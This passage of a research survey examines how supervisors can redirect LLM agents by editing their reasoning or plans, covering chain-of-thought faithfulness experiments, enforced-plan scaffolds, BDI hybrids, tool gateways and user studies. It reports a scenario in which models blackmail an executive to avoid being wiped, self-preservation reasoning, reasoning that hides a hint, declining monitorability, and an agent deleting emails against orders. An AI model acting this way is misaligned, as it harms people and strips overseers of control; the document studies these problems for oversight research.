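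The model also usually settles on a direction before writing it down. The forced choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, after switching six times on average. In the 753 decisions where the model eventually wrote a clear commitment to one direction, the forced choice had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. A supervisor who waits to read "I'll go left" may therefore learn of the choice several paragraphs late. The supervisor may still be able to change it, because the added sentence could overturn even a choice the model was almost certain of.

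Stated facts again had less influence on the action. The researchers asked the model six questions about its surroundings before and after each of 682 changes in its preferred direction. The correctness of at least one answer changed in only 14 of these cases. In three examples, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway. A BDI agent can also make a bad choice from correct beliefs, but only if its plans allow it, and a programmer can then find the plan and add the missing precondition.

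### Letting the agent carry on

In these experiments the model had to act soon after the edit. A working agent might keep reasoning, and could then follow the correction through or reject it.

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reversed the first step of an agent's reasoning and let the agent, based on GPT-4o, write the rest again. The score for each case was

φ = 1 − *S*(*a*, *a*\*)

where *a* is the original answer, *a*\* is the answer after the change, and *S* is how similar a second model judged them to be, from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means that the change made no difference. The answer stayed nearly the same in 96% of science questions and 92% of general knowledge questions, but only 20% of mathematics problems. In one case, the agent had to start from a denial that people cause climate change, and it still reached its original answer.

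Khanzadeh's conclusion that the reasoning is often theatre doesn't follow, because the agent often noticed the contradiction in its later steps and returned to what it had learned in training. An agent that writes "Wait, that's wrong" and then gives the right answer has acted on its reasoning, including the correction. The results are also weak evidence, since the test covered answers rather than actions and the paper gives the sample as 500 queries in one place and 30 reasoning traces in another. The difference between the subjects still makes sense, because a model can recall a fact about the climate without working anything out, but each step of a long calculation depends on the one before.

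*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studies the same problem in a higher-stakes scenario, which Anthropic researchers had designed earlier. A model controls a company's email and learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair.

The researchers tried to prevent the threat by inserting a sentence into the model's reasoning, such as one that expressed doubt or raised an ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from another model or from the same model in another context. For comparison, they had the model continue its reasoning from the same point many times and picked a continuation that expressed the intended idea in the model's own words.

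Handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect on how often the model blackmailed. Sentences the model had generated for that exact point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. The pattern was the same in a similar scenario about exposing wrongdoing.

The handwritten and resampled sentences differed much less in their effect on the next few lines. In the blackmail scenario, the plan shifted immediately after 64.7% of the handwritten sentences and 67.4% of the resampled ones. The handwritten sentences did change what the model wrote next, but the change usually didn't last until the final action, and the model seems to have returned to its earlier plan. A supervisor who corrects a scratchpad would therefore need to read past the next sentence to see whether the correction lasted.

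Besides sounding natural, the resampled sentences may have included details that the handwritten ones lacked, such as a particular person to contact instead, because the researchers matched them to the intended idea by a measure of similarity. Handwritten sentences with the same details might have worked better. Naming an action could also help explain why Okcu and colleagues' single sentence was so effective. But their model had to answer immediately, and it probably would have switched back some of the time if it had been free to continue.

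A supervisor could also edit by resampling, which means asking the model for several continuations from the same point and choosing one that goes in the right direction. The model would then be less likely to abandon it than a correction the supervisor wrote. But the supervisor can choose only from what the model would write anyway, so if the model never proposes the coast road, the supervisor can't select it. Generating many continuations also takes a lot of compute, and Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to later analysis than to live use.

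### Which sentences matter?

Deleting a sentence once may achieve little, because the model can write the same thing again two lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore measured how many times they had to intervene before an idea stayed out of the reasoning, which they call its resilience. They also measured what difference its complete absence made. They sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and compared how often each occurred:

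importance = Σ *P*without(*a*) log [*P*without(*a*) / *P*with(*a*)]

Here *P*with(*a*) is the probability of outcome *a* when the sentence is present, and *P*without(*a*) is its probability when neither that sentence nor anything like it appears. The result is 0 if the sentence makes no difference.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had effect scores of about 0.001 to 0.003. They were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after one to four interventions. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a decision to email the executive about his affair, had a larger effect and were harder to remove.

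A person reading this reasoning would probably take the sentence about survival as the motive and try to correct it, but according to these results, that would hardly affect the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that the models may still have had this motive, since it could influence the network without appearing in words. The finding also comes from only one scenario and four models from 2025, though it fits the other experiments well. A supervisor can best change an action by changing the sentence that states what the agent is going to do.

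Sometimes there is no such sentence. Macar and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied this reasoning, one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish.

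The more sentences of the reasoning the researchers copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The reasoning led the model to its answer but didn't reveal why it favored that answer, so it met only part of the standard for a faithful scratchpad. A supervisor could redirect this model by replacing its reasoning, but couldn't find the mistake by reading that reasoning.

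### Would a more stubborn agent also resist its supervisor?

An agent that acts on whatever its scratchpad contains is easy to direct but also easy to mislead. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted agents to recognise bad actions. They showed Qwen3-8B two possible next steps in the household game ALFWorld, one from an expert and one the model had proposed. The model reasoned about both and received a reward if it chose the expert's.

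The researchers then tested the model on 400 new pairs. In one version, they inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action, presented it as reasoning the model had already written, and had the model write only the choice. The figures are percentages of the 400 pairs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the expert's action after its own reasoning | 45.00 | 86.50 |
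| Chose the expert's action with no reasoning | 46.25 | 80.75 |
| Chose the expert's action after the wrong argument | 2.25 | 50.75 |
| Followed the wrong argument | 81.75 | 28.25 |

This is an improvement if the wrong argument comes from an attacker or from the model's own confusion. But a supervisor who edits the scratchpad also influences the agent through its written reasoning. If training teaches an agent to distrust arguments that appear there, the agent may also distrust a person's corrections.

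The worry is most serious when the supervisor wants something that looks like a mistake. Suppose the supervisor edits truck 4's reasoning to send it by the longer coast road, because a convoy needs the bridge. A model trained to prefer what an expert driver would normally do might reject the longer road. Okcu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their added sentence worked less often when the model was confident, and this kind of training may well make a model more confident.

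A more hopeful reading is that the trained model may have become better at judging the actions themselves, in which case it would reject a bad argument and accept a good one. It was still using its scratchpad, because the wrong argument lowered its accuracy by 30 percentage points compared with no reasoning at all.

The data don't show which reading is right, because every inserted argument was wrong and none represented a supervisor's wishes. The researchers also tested the model right after this stage of training, before the further training that made it a finished agent. A better experiment would take the 54 pairs that the trained model got wrong after its own reasoning and insert a correct argument for each. It would also need cases where both actions are acceptable and the supervisor prefers one. If the trained model followed correct arguments and preferences as readily as the original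 model did, the worry would largely disappear.

A bad result might not matter much if the supervisor could direct the agent another way. The model can't reliably tell a person's edits to its scratchpad from its own earlier words, but a message from the supervisor is at least labelled. An agent that questions its own reasoning but obeys labelled instructions would be harder to mislead and still possible to direct. However, the supervisor could no longer quietly fix one thought, and would have to rely on the agent to follow the instruction.

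### Training the link between words and actions

Training might also make an agent more responsive to corrections. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a robot's control network to write a plan, its current subtask and the next movement before it moved the robot's arm. They trained it on recordings of successful movements with this text added, so it repeatedly saw a stated subtask followed by a matching movement. When the robot made a mistake, a person could describe it in ordinary language, and a corrected version of the written reasoning changed what the robot did.

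If the robot writes "pick up the cup" as its next subtask and the person wanted the spoon, the person can change that short phrase. The subtask serves much the same purpose as a step in an explicit plan, although no interpreter ensures that the arm carries it out. It is probably easier to train a robot to follow its written subtasks than to train a coding agent to do so. "Pick up the spoon" corresponds to a few seconds of movement, and anyone can see whether the arm did it, while "make the login code safer" could correspond to hundreds of different edits.

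Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a more general method for language models. They add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative, and on others that had not been altered in this way. The reasoning became more consistent with the output across these settings.

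This is good evidence that training can strengthen the connection, but a supervisor needs edits to the reasoning to change the action, and consistency doesn't guarantee that. A model could settle on its answer first and then write reasoning that matches it perfectly. The reasoning would be highly informative, but editing it might not change the answer. Bakker and Anwar also found that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, which is closer to what a supervisor needs. The most useful check would be to repeat Mouseli and Moayedi's edits on a model before and after this training and see whether a corrected fact now changes the action.

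### How legible is the reasoning of current models?

But the leading models of late 2026 seem to be getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted at length in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more capable. It based this on two imperfect indicators, one of which is how well a model performs without writing any reasoning. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute published similar findings from its pre-release tests of leading models. Its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties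 that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

These reports examine whether an observer can detect bad behaviour, not whether a supervisor can change an action by editing the text. The two questions are related, though. Mouseli and Moayedi's small models needed to write their reasoning down to keep track of three or four locks, which is why swapping the text had such a large effect. A stronger model could probably track that many without writing anything, and an edit to its scratchpad might then come after the decision or have no effect on it. None of the editing experiments used a leading model of late 2026, so how far this has already happened is unknown.

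## What changes when software outside the model enforces the plan?

If an agent may ignore corrections to its own text, a supervisor can have other software store the plan. In a planner-executor scaffold, one call to the model produces the plan, the software stores its steps, and each later call gives the model one step to carry out. This fixes the order in which the model receives the steps, but guarantees much less about what the model does with each one.

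### Three ways to run an agent

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* compares the same models on the same tasks under three conditions:

- **No plan:** a ReAct loop chooses one action at a time.
- **Plan as text:** the model picks a type of plan and writes one. The plan then goes into the prompt of the same ReAct loop.
- **Enforced plan:** the model picks a type of plan, and a simple program called a router passes the task to an executor, which is software built to run that type.

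The model can choose from four types, which the researchers call planning modes:

- **Predefined:** the model writes all the steps at the start. The executor hands them out one by one and never changes the list.
- **Sequential:** the executor hands out one step, then asks the model to look at the result and revise the remaining steps if necessary.
- **Hierarchical:** the model splits the task into subgoals and splits those again, up to three levels deep. Separate calls to the model carry out the smallest pieces.
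- **Search:** the model writes up to four rival plans. The executor runs each one from a fresh copy of the environment, and a model acting as judge picks the best run.

The predefined mode is close to what Agre and Chapman called plan-as-program. The hierarchical mode resembles HTN planning, but the model decides how to break down the task as it goes, and no stored methods determine which breakdowns are allowed.

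The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, none of which is among the strongest models of late 2026. The tests covered 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 500 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, 1,341 web tasks from Mind2Web and 204 web tasks from WebArena.

### How often did an unenforced plan survive?

A rule-based program checked the runs that had a plan only as text. It matched each step of the plan to the agent's actions and passed a run only if every step appeared in the planned order, though extra actions in between were allowed. In one run that passed, the plan was to take a mug from a countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. The agent went to the wrong countertop first, but then did everything in order.

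The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, for DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma in that order.

| Tasks | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27 / 24 / 22 | 53 / 67 / 92 | 37 / 37 / 50 | 21 / 10 / 5 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Mind2Web | 45 / 36 / 28 | 73 / 62 / 70 | 39 / 32 / 25 | 31 / 18 / 13 | 10 / 9 / 13 | 6 / 4 / 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25 / 24 / 12 | 33 / 48 / 33 | 26 / 22 / 13 | 16 / 14 / 4 | 21 / 6 / 6 | 0 / 4 / 0 |
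| WebArena | 68 / 42 / 61 | 85 / 66 / 76 | 69 / 59 / 66 | 64 / 40 / 54 | 45 / 18 / 52 | 25 / 5 / 33 |

The overall rates run from 12% to 68%, a wider range than the 22–45% in the paper's abstract. The abstract leaves out WebArena, but Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench is still below the abstract's range. The paper's text also gives higher rates and shorter plans for WebArena than its table does, so the WebArena row is less certain than the others.

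Gemma scored 50% on household plans of four or five steps but 5% on plans of six or seven. Some decline is inevitable when a plan counts only if every step succeeds, but if Gemma had the same independent chance of completing each step, it would have scored about 36% on the longer plans.

Some runs may have been wrongly counted as failures, though. Most of DeepSeek's household plans were sequential, and a sequential plan is supposed to change as the agent learns more, but the program compared each run with the original steps. People also found it hard to judge whether a run had followed its plan. Two annotators who each read 100 household runs agreed on only 71 of them, and agreement between the program and each annotator was slightly lower.

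The researchers didn't apply this test to the enforced runs. They treat the order as guaranteed because the log shows when the executor issued each step. The log records the instructions the software issued, while the table describes what agents did, so the two aren't directly comparable.

### Does obedience explain the better results?

Enforcing the plan in software, rather than leaving it as text, raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. The 92% and 44% figures come from forcing one mode on every task, and the researchers picked the best mode after seeing the results. When DeepSeek chose the mode itself, it reached 72% on ALFWorld and 42% on SWE-bench Verified.

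The next table gives DeepSeek's success rates in percent.

| Condition | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0 | 38.4 | 45.5 | 5.8 |
| Plan as text | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.2 | 3.8 |
| Enforced: predefined | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| Enforced: sequential | 63.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 5.3 |
| Enforced: hierarchical | 84.0 | 44.2 | 53.7 | 4.1 |
| Enforced: search | 91.8 | 40.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
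| Enforced: model chooses the mode | 72.1 | 41.5 | 46.0 | 5.1 |

The predefined mode is the best test of obedience to a plan because it adds no replanning or competing plans. In this mode, DeepSeek scored about eight points higher on ALFWorld and one higher on SWE-bench than when it was given the plan as text, but ten lower on WebArena. A fixed plan probably works poorly on websites because the agent often can't know what a page contains until it gets there.

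The other models gained more from enforcement on some benchmarks. Gemma went from 15% to 52% on ALFWorld, while Qwen's result hardly changed. Gemma did so badly on ALFWorld's household tasks without enforcement that receiving one small job at a time may have helped it whatever the order. On SWE-bench, both models improved by roughly 8 to 12 points.

Much of the large gain on ALFWorld comes from the search mode, which gets several attempts at each task. To test whether the extra attempts alone explained the gain, the researchers ran the agent three times without a plan and had the same kind of judge pick a run. DeepSeek then reached 53%. With a judge that always picked a successful run when there was one, it would have reached 60%, still far short of 92%.

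More attempts alone therefore can't explain that gain. A more likely explanation is that the rival plans contain different guesses. If the agent has to heat a tomato and doesn't know where it is, one plan can start at the fridge and another at the countertop. This benefit of planning comes from having varied plans, not from making the agent stick to one.

On SWE-bench, three unplanned runs and a judge reached 41%, slightly better than the search mode and more than halfway from 36% to the hierarchical mode's 44%. The hierarchical mode generally makes more model calls and produces more text than an ordinary ReAct loop, and the researchers didn't test an unplanned agent with the same budget. Extra text doesn't explain everything, since DeepSeek's search mode used less text than the hierarchical mode on ALFWorld and succeeded more often.

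The hierarchical agents also carried out very little of their plans for fixing bugs. The only figures come from one set of runs, in which DeepSeek planned an average of 13.7 pieces of work per bug and completed 2.0. It finished the whole plan for one bug in 200. Some planned work may have been impossible, because the researchers had blocked the command for running tests, and one hierarchical plan they reprint ends with running the full test suite. This mode was still the best one for bugs, but not because the agents did everything they had planned.

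Another drawback of search for a supervisor is that it needs an environment the software can reset. A scaffold can try each rival plan on its own copy of a code repository, but it can't send truck 4 over the bridge to the clinic, then undo the trip and recover the fuel and supplies to compare the coast road.

### Who should choose the mode?

The models were poor at choosing a mode for a particular task. The researchers shuffled each model's choices at random among the tasks, so that it still picked each mode as often as before. The real choices did between 2.5 points worse and 0.9 points better than the shuffled ones, and none of these differences was statistically reliable. Each model seems to pick some modes more often than others regardless of the task.

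More reasoning before the choice didn't reliably help. It lowered DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld from 72% to 66%. Giving the model eight worked examples then raised the rate to 81%, but the gains on the other three benchmarks were at most about five points.

Even a perfect choice of mode might not help much. The researchers calculated how many tasks the agent would solve if it used a mode that worked whenever there was one. On most benchmarks, running the single best mode three times solved about as many. A supervisor with many similar tasks would probably do better to test the modes beforehand and settle on one than to have the model choose each time.

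Rating how good the plans look cannot replace such a test. A second model rated DeepSeek's and Qwen's ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and the ratings correlated only weakly with success, no stronger than 0.18. DeepSeek's text-only plans tied for its highest average rating but had its lowest success rate.

### Inside a step

In the predefined mode, the executor's prompt describes each step as "a HINT, not a rigid script", which the model should ignore if it doesn't match what the task needs. The same instruction applies to the calls that carry out the smallest pieces of a hierarchical plan and to runs in the search mode.

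Letting the agent depart from a step makes sense because a plan written before the agent has seen the kitchen will sometimes send it to the wrong cupboard, and it will fail if it has to follow that step. But this freedom limits what a supervisor gains by editing the plan. Suppose truck 4's task is to survey the public buildings on the coast, and the supervisor removes the school from the stored plan. The executor will no longer issue steps that mention the school, but the model can still see the original task and could visit the school while it is supposed to be checking the road next to it.

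The executor also moves on when the model runs out of its budget of actions, gets stuck, or reports that it has finished the step. If "check the bridge" comes before "cross the bridge", the predefined executor will give the model the second step even if the first one failed. An HTN operator for crossing could have the precondition that someone has found the bridge safe. A list of steps in the right order has no such precondition unless somebody adds it.

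A designer can make enforcement stricter. During "check the road", the software could offer the model a map and a camera but no command for driving. It could also require evidence of the result, such as a photograph of the bridge, before releasing the next step. The narrower the step, the less the model can do that the plan doesn't mention. But an agent without a driving command can't move out of the way of a flood, so somebody has to foresee that it might need to. Agre and Chapman raised the same objection earlier about an executive with no judgment of its own.

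### A BDI engine around a language model

Another approach keeps the BDI interpreter and uses a language model only for certain jobs. The interpreter carries out the actions in a plan exactly as written, so the model cannot reinterpret a step.

*BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) describes one such system, NatBDI. Its beliefs and plans are sentences that people can read and edit. One plan in its library is to open the cupboard and take the metal pot. It applies if the task is to get the pot, the agent is in the kitchen, and the agent sees that the cupboard is closed.

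The interpreter can't match these conditions to the agent's beliefs symbol by symbol, because the wording may differ. A language model therefore judges whether one sentence follows from another. For a plan with conditions *C* and an agent with beliefs *B*, the rule is

applicable = ⋀*c*∈*C* ⋁*b*∈*B* follows(*c*, *b*)

Every condition must follow from at least one belief. For example, the belief "This room is called the kitchen" is enough to satisfy the condition "you are in the kitchen".

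If no plan applies, a separately trained network chooses the next action. Ichida and colleagues tested the combination in ScienceWorld, a text game based on primary-school science. On a task that involved melting a substance, the average score out of 1 rose from 0.03 with no written plans to 0.67 with 13. On an easier task, it rose from 0.66 to 0.98 with 30 plans. The melting result comes from only nine versions of the task, but the written plans clearly accounted for almost all of the score there.

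A supervisor would gain a lot from this design, but it has two gaps. The first is that the language model can misjudge a condition. When the smallest of three models judged the conditions, the same 13 plans scored only 0.23 on the melting task. A supervisor who wrote "if the bridge looks unsafe, wait" would depend on the model to recognise an unsafe bridge from its description.

The other gap is that the network takes over when no plan applies. If a supervisor deletes the plan for crossing the bridge, the network may still make the agent cross it. In an ordinary BDI agent, deleting the only plan for an action prevents the action.

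### Letting the model write the plans

In a system from 2025, a language model writes plans for the library while the agent is running. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, tested it on an agent that has to find its home on a grid and starts with no plans at all. It works as follows:

1. The agent adopts the goal of reaching home, and the interpreter finds no plan for it.
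2. The software writes a prompt that describes the goal, the agent's beliefs, and the actions available to it.
3. The model replies with one or more plans in a fixed format. They may contain new subgoals but no new actions.
4. The software adds the plans to the library, and the interpreter carries on as if they had always been there.

One suitable set of plans would be to stop if the agent is at home, move towards home if it is in sight, and otherwise move in a random free direction and try again. If the agent has no plan for picking a free direction, the interpreter prompts the model for one when it reaches that subgoal.

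GPT-4.1 produced plans that reached home in all five of its runs, Claude 3.7 in three, DeepSeek V3 in two and Gemini 2.5 Pro in one. Five runs are too few to rank the models, and much stronger ones have appeared since. But the failures show that a plan can be in the right format and still be wrong, as with the HTN methods that LLMs wrote.

The restriction on actions helps with control, because no generated plan can directly delete a file if nobody has given the agent an action for doing so. The design also stores the plan, so the supervisor can read, change or remove it before the agent uses it again. However, the interpreter runs a new plan as soon as it arrives. A supervisor who wanted to see it first would need an extra approval step, and might have to give that approval at a bad time, because the agent asks for a new plan when something unexpected has happened.

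The model can also take several seconds to respond. Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan, so the agent can continue its other work. Programmers must now describe in ordinary language what each belief, goal and action means.

Other hybrids give the LLM different jobs. *Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando) uses one to translate between people and existing BDI agents, so a supervisor doesn't have to learn the agents' own language. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, 2026) gives the LLM a much larger role, having it produce the beliefs, desires and intentions as well as reusable plans.

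A supervisor's changes to an agent's records may be less secure when the model writes more of those records. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that telling an LLM a new fact doesn't permanently revise what the model "knows". The fact lasts only as long as it stays in the context. Whether a separate store of beliefs solves this depends on what else can write to it. NatBDI replaces all its beliefs after every action with what the environment reports. If a supervisor adds "the bridge is closed" and the next report doesn't mention the bridge, the correction is lost.

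*The Cognitive Hourglass* (Ricci, Mariani and colleagues, 2024) argues that people will need a layer of concepts such as goals and plans to understand and control agents, whatever the underlying technology. That seems right, provided the layer determines what the agent does. If the model rewrites a list of intentions to match its latest action, the list would help the supervisor no more than any other written plan.

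### The seven operations with enforcement

Software that enforces the plan restores at least part of every operation on the supervisor's list. None of the experiments with these systems had a person redirect an agent during a task, so the table describes what the designs make possible, not how well they work in use.

| What the supervisor wants | What the software can do | What remains difficult |
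|---|---|---|
| Require permission for a class of actions | Hold a tool call until the supervisor approves it | The software has to recognise the class |
| Choose between methods | Rank the plans in a hybrid's library, or force a planning mode | The preferred method may not be in the library |
| Fix a parameter | Reject any call that uses another value | Orders already sent keep the old value |
| Add, remove or reorder steps | Change the stored list before handing out the next step | Replanning may undo the change, and the model may do a removed step during another one |
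| Pause and resume | Save the agent's place in the plan | The current step may be half finished, and later ones out of date |
| Abort with clean-up | Block the remaining steps while the clean-up runs | Somebody has to write the clean-up, or check what a model wrote |
| Ask what comes next and why | Look up the next step and the subgoal it serves | The plan doesn't list the actions inside the step |

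The loss of flexibility is easiest to see when the supervisor removes a step. In the sequential mode, the model can rewrite the remaining steps after each result. If the supervisor removes the stop at the school, the next rewrite may put it back, because the original task still includes it. A designer can prevent this by locking the supervisor's edits, but then the agent can't restore the stop even if it learns that people at the school are injured. The agent could propose the change and wait for approval. This works only if the supervisor notices the request and understands the plan well enough to answer it.

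### Checking each tool call

A permission check doesn't need a plan. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* describes an execution gateway, software that checks every tool call from the model before carrying it out. In the chapter's example, an agent that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles may read sensor data and run simulations. It may also reduce a vehicle's power, but only within set limits and only if the change can be reversed. If a call fails a check, the gateway blocks it and the agent refers the problem to a person.

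Such a gateway restores the kind of veto that TIGER's permission rules gave a supervisor. If Summer Yue's order not to delete emails without approval had been a rule in the gateway, the emails would have been safe even if OpenClaw's model forgot the order.

The rule has to cover every route to the same result. A gateway that blocks only the usual delete command may let through a script that overwrites the files instead. Giving the agent read-only access to the files is safer, because then none of its commands can change them.

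Deleting files is an easy case because the supervisor wants to hear about every deletion, whatever it is for. Other orders depend on the purpose of an action, as in "Ask me before you give up on any high-priority survey". Suppose truck 4 is halfway through such a survey when the clinic runs out of insulin. An LLM agent issues this command:

send_truck(truck = 4, destination = clinic)

The agent might intend to deliver the insulin and then finish the survey, or it might have decided to give up the survey and use the truck for deliveries from now on. The supervisor wants a say only in the second case.

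| | Postponing the survey | Giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Send truck 4 to the clinic | Send truck 4 to the clinic |
| State of the survey | Half finished | Half finished |
| What the agent intends afterwards | Return to the survey | Make more deliveries |
| What a gateway does | Treats both the same | Treats both the same |
| What TIGER does | Runs the plan without asking | Asks first, because the plan has the feature Abandon |

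The gateway could refer every trip that interrupts a survey to the supervisor, who would then have to deal with many harmless requests, but if it refers none, it misses the trips that matter. Checking the state of the world as well as the command doesn't separate the harmless trips from the ones that matter, because the survey is half finished in both cases. TIGER can distinguish them because they are different plans with different labels.

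The designer could make the agent state its purpose with each command. The gateway could then check that purpose, but the model may write "postpone" and never send the truck back. A second model could infer the purpose from the history, which might catch obvious cases, but it couldn't reliably detect a decision that the agent hasn't written down or hasn't made yet.

The software would do better to act on the stated purpose. If the agent says it is postponing the survey, the software can keep the survey on a list of open tasks, set a time for the truck to return, and refuse to give the truck other work after the insulin delivery. To give up the survey, the agent would have to ask to remove it from the list, and the gateway can recognise that request. The agent could still leave the truck parked at the clinic, and the software would alert the supervisor only after the return time passed, when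 the survey might already be hours late.

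## Do people steer better when they can see and edit the plan?

Software that enforces a plan will also enforce the mistakes in it, unless the supervisor notices them first. In studies from 2024 to 2026, people liked being able to edit plans and sometimes fixed bad ones. But they also trusted most of the flawed plans they saw and made some good plans worse.

### What an edit changes

Microsoft's Magentic-UI is an experimental agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, users can change its plan in an editor or by typing feedback before it does anything. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe the procedure:

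1. A language model called the orchestrator writes a list of steps. Each has a title, some details and the name of the helper agent that will carry it out.
2. The user edits the list, asks for a new one or accepts it. After an edit, the orchestrator writes an updated plan for the user to review.
3. Once the user accepts a plan, the software keeps track of the current step. In each round, the orchestrator judges whether that step is complete and writes an instruction for one of the helpers.
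4. When a step is complete, the software moves on to the next. If the orchestrator decides that the plan has to change, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.

Editing the plan changes the program's control flow, but a model still interprets every step, as in other planner-executor scaffolds. A model rewrites the plan when the supervisor edits it, so the supervisor needs to reread it afterwards.

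Microsoft has since moved away from this design. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* describes a successor that plans one step at a time, which makes it easier to change course during a long task. The successor still pauses for approval at critical points such as payments, but the announcement doesn't mention an editor for the whole plan. The older version is still available separately, according to Microsoft's *MagenticLite*.

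Coding agents often have a plan mode. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a plan but normally can't edit the source code until the user approves the plan. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar restriction in another coding agent. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that the user can open Claude Code's plan in a text editor and change it before the agent continues. Editing the plan changes the text the model works from, while approving it changes what the software allows the model to do.

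When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, the first option usually also turns on auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to. That model blocks actions that go beyond the request, affect unfamiliar systems or seem to be prompted by hostile text. An agent could take the planned steps in the wrong order and still pass all these checks. Anthropic's *plan mode*, part of a training course, says that a log records who accepted the plan, though it can't record whether they read it.

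### Editing during the work

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for editable plans. It describes a GPT-4o-based tool that puts a plan inside a researcher's own project document. The researcher can assign each step to the agent or keep it, and the agent stops when it reaches a step the researcher kept. The researcher can also run one step at a time, correct its output (for example, by removing an irrelevant paper from a search) and then change the later steps. These edits also affect control flow, although a large change to one step can lead a model to replace all the steps after it.

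Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent, using open questions from their own projects. They gave Cocoa a median of 4 out of 5 for ease of steering, compared with 3 for the chat. With Cocoa, they spent 34% of the session inspecting output, compared with 54% with the chat, and more time correcting it. They edited 28 of 86 steps, added 12 and deleted 4.

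The two tools didn't differ reliably in ease of use or in how useful people found the results. Participants may have felt more in control without getting better work from the agent. The chat had no plan and no way to edit output directly, so the comparison can't show whether the plan or the editing made the difference.

In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week and kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions and close reading. An editable plan can therefore help people divide the work as well as correct the agent.

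More editing tools don't necessarily produce better plans. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, had 13 people at an industry research lab correct plans drawn as graphs. Everyone used two versions of the system. The basic version let them edit the graph by hand or send written feedback on the whole plan. The advanced version also let them send feedback on a selected part, and merge or split steps with a model's help. The plans were slightly better with the basic version, although merging and splitting steps with the model's help took less mental effort than doing so by hand.

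The software applied manual edits exactly, but it passed written feedback to a model that rewrote the plan. Participants considered feedback on the whole plan easy but risky. Restricting the rewrite to one part protected the other steps but often broke the plan. In a separate test on mathematics problems, 84.0% of plans gave the right answer after the model rewrote the whole plan, compared with 54.5% when it saw and rewrote only the selected part.

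### Trust in a plausible plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is a much larger study, in which 248 people used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulation. About half could edit the assistant's plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Separately, about half could approve or correct each action as the assistant carried out the plan. Three of the original plans were good and three had faults.

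Before the assistant started, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table covers the two groups in which the assistant carried out the plan alone. The 63 people in one group could only see the plan, while the 61 in the other could edit it. The researchers published how often trust matched the plan's quality, and the table converts this into how often people trusted the plan.

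| Task | Quality of the original plan (out of 5) | Trusted the original plan | Correct result without editing | Average quality after editing | Correct result with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% | 2.3 | 10% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% | 2.9 | 66% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 2.7 | 36% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% | 4.3 | 75% |
| Return flight | 5 | 87% | 98% | 4.6 | 92% |
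| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 4.7 | 3% |

Trust ranged from 79% to 94%, while success ranged from 0% to 98%. People seem to have trusted almost any plan that was neatly organised and covered most of the request.

Trust counted as justified if a person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. Being able to edit the plan didn't improve this score. All four groups averaged about 0.50, which is what someone would score by trusting all six original plans.

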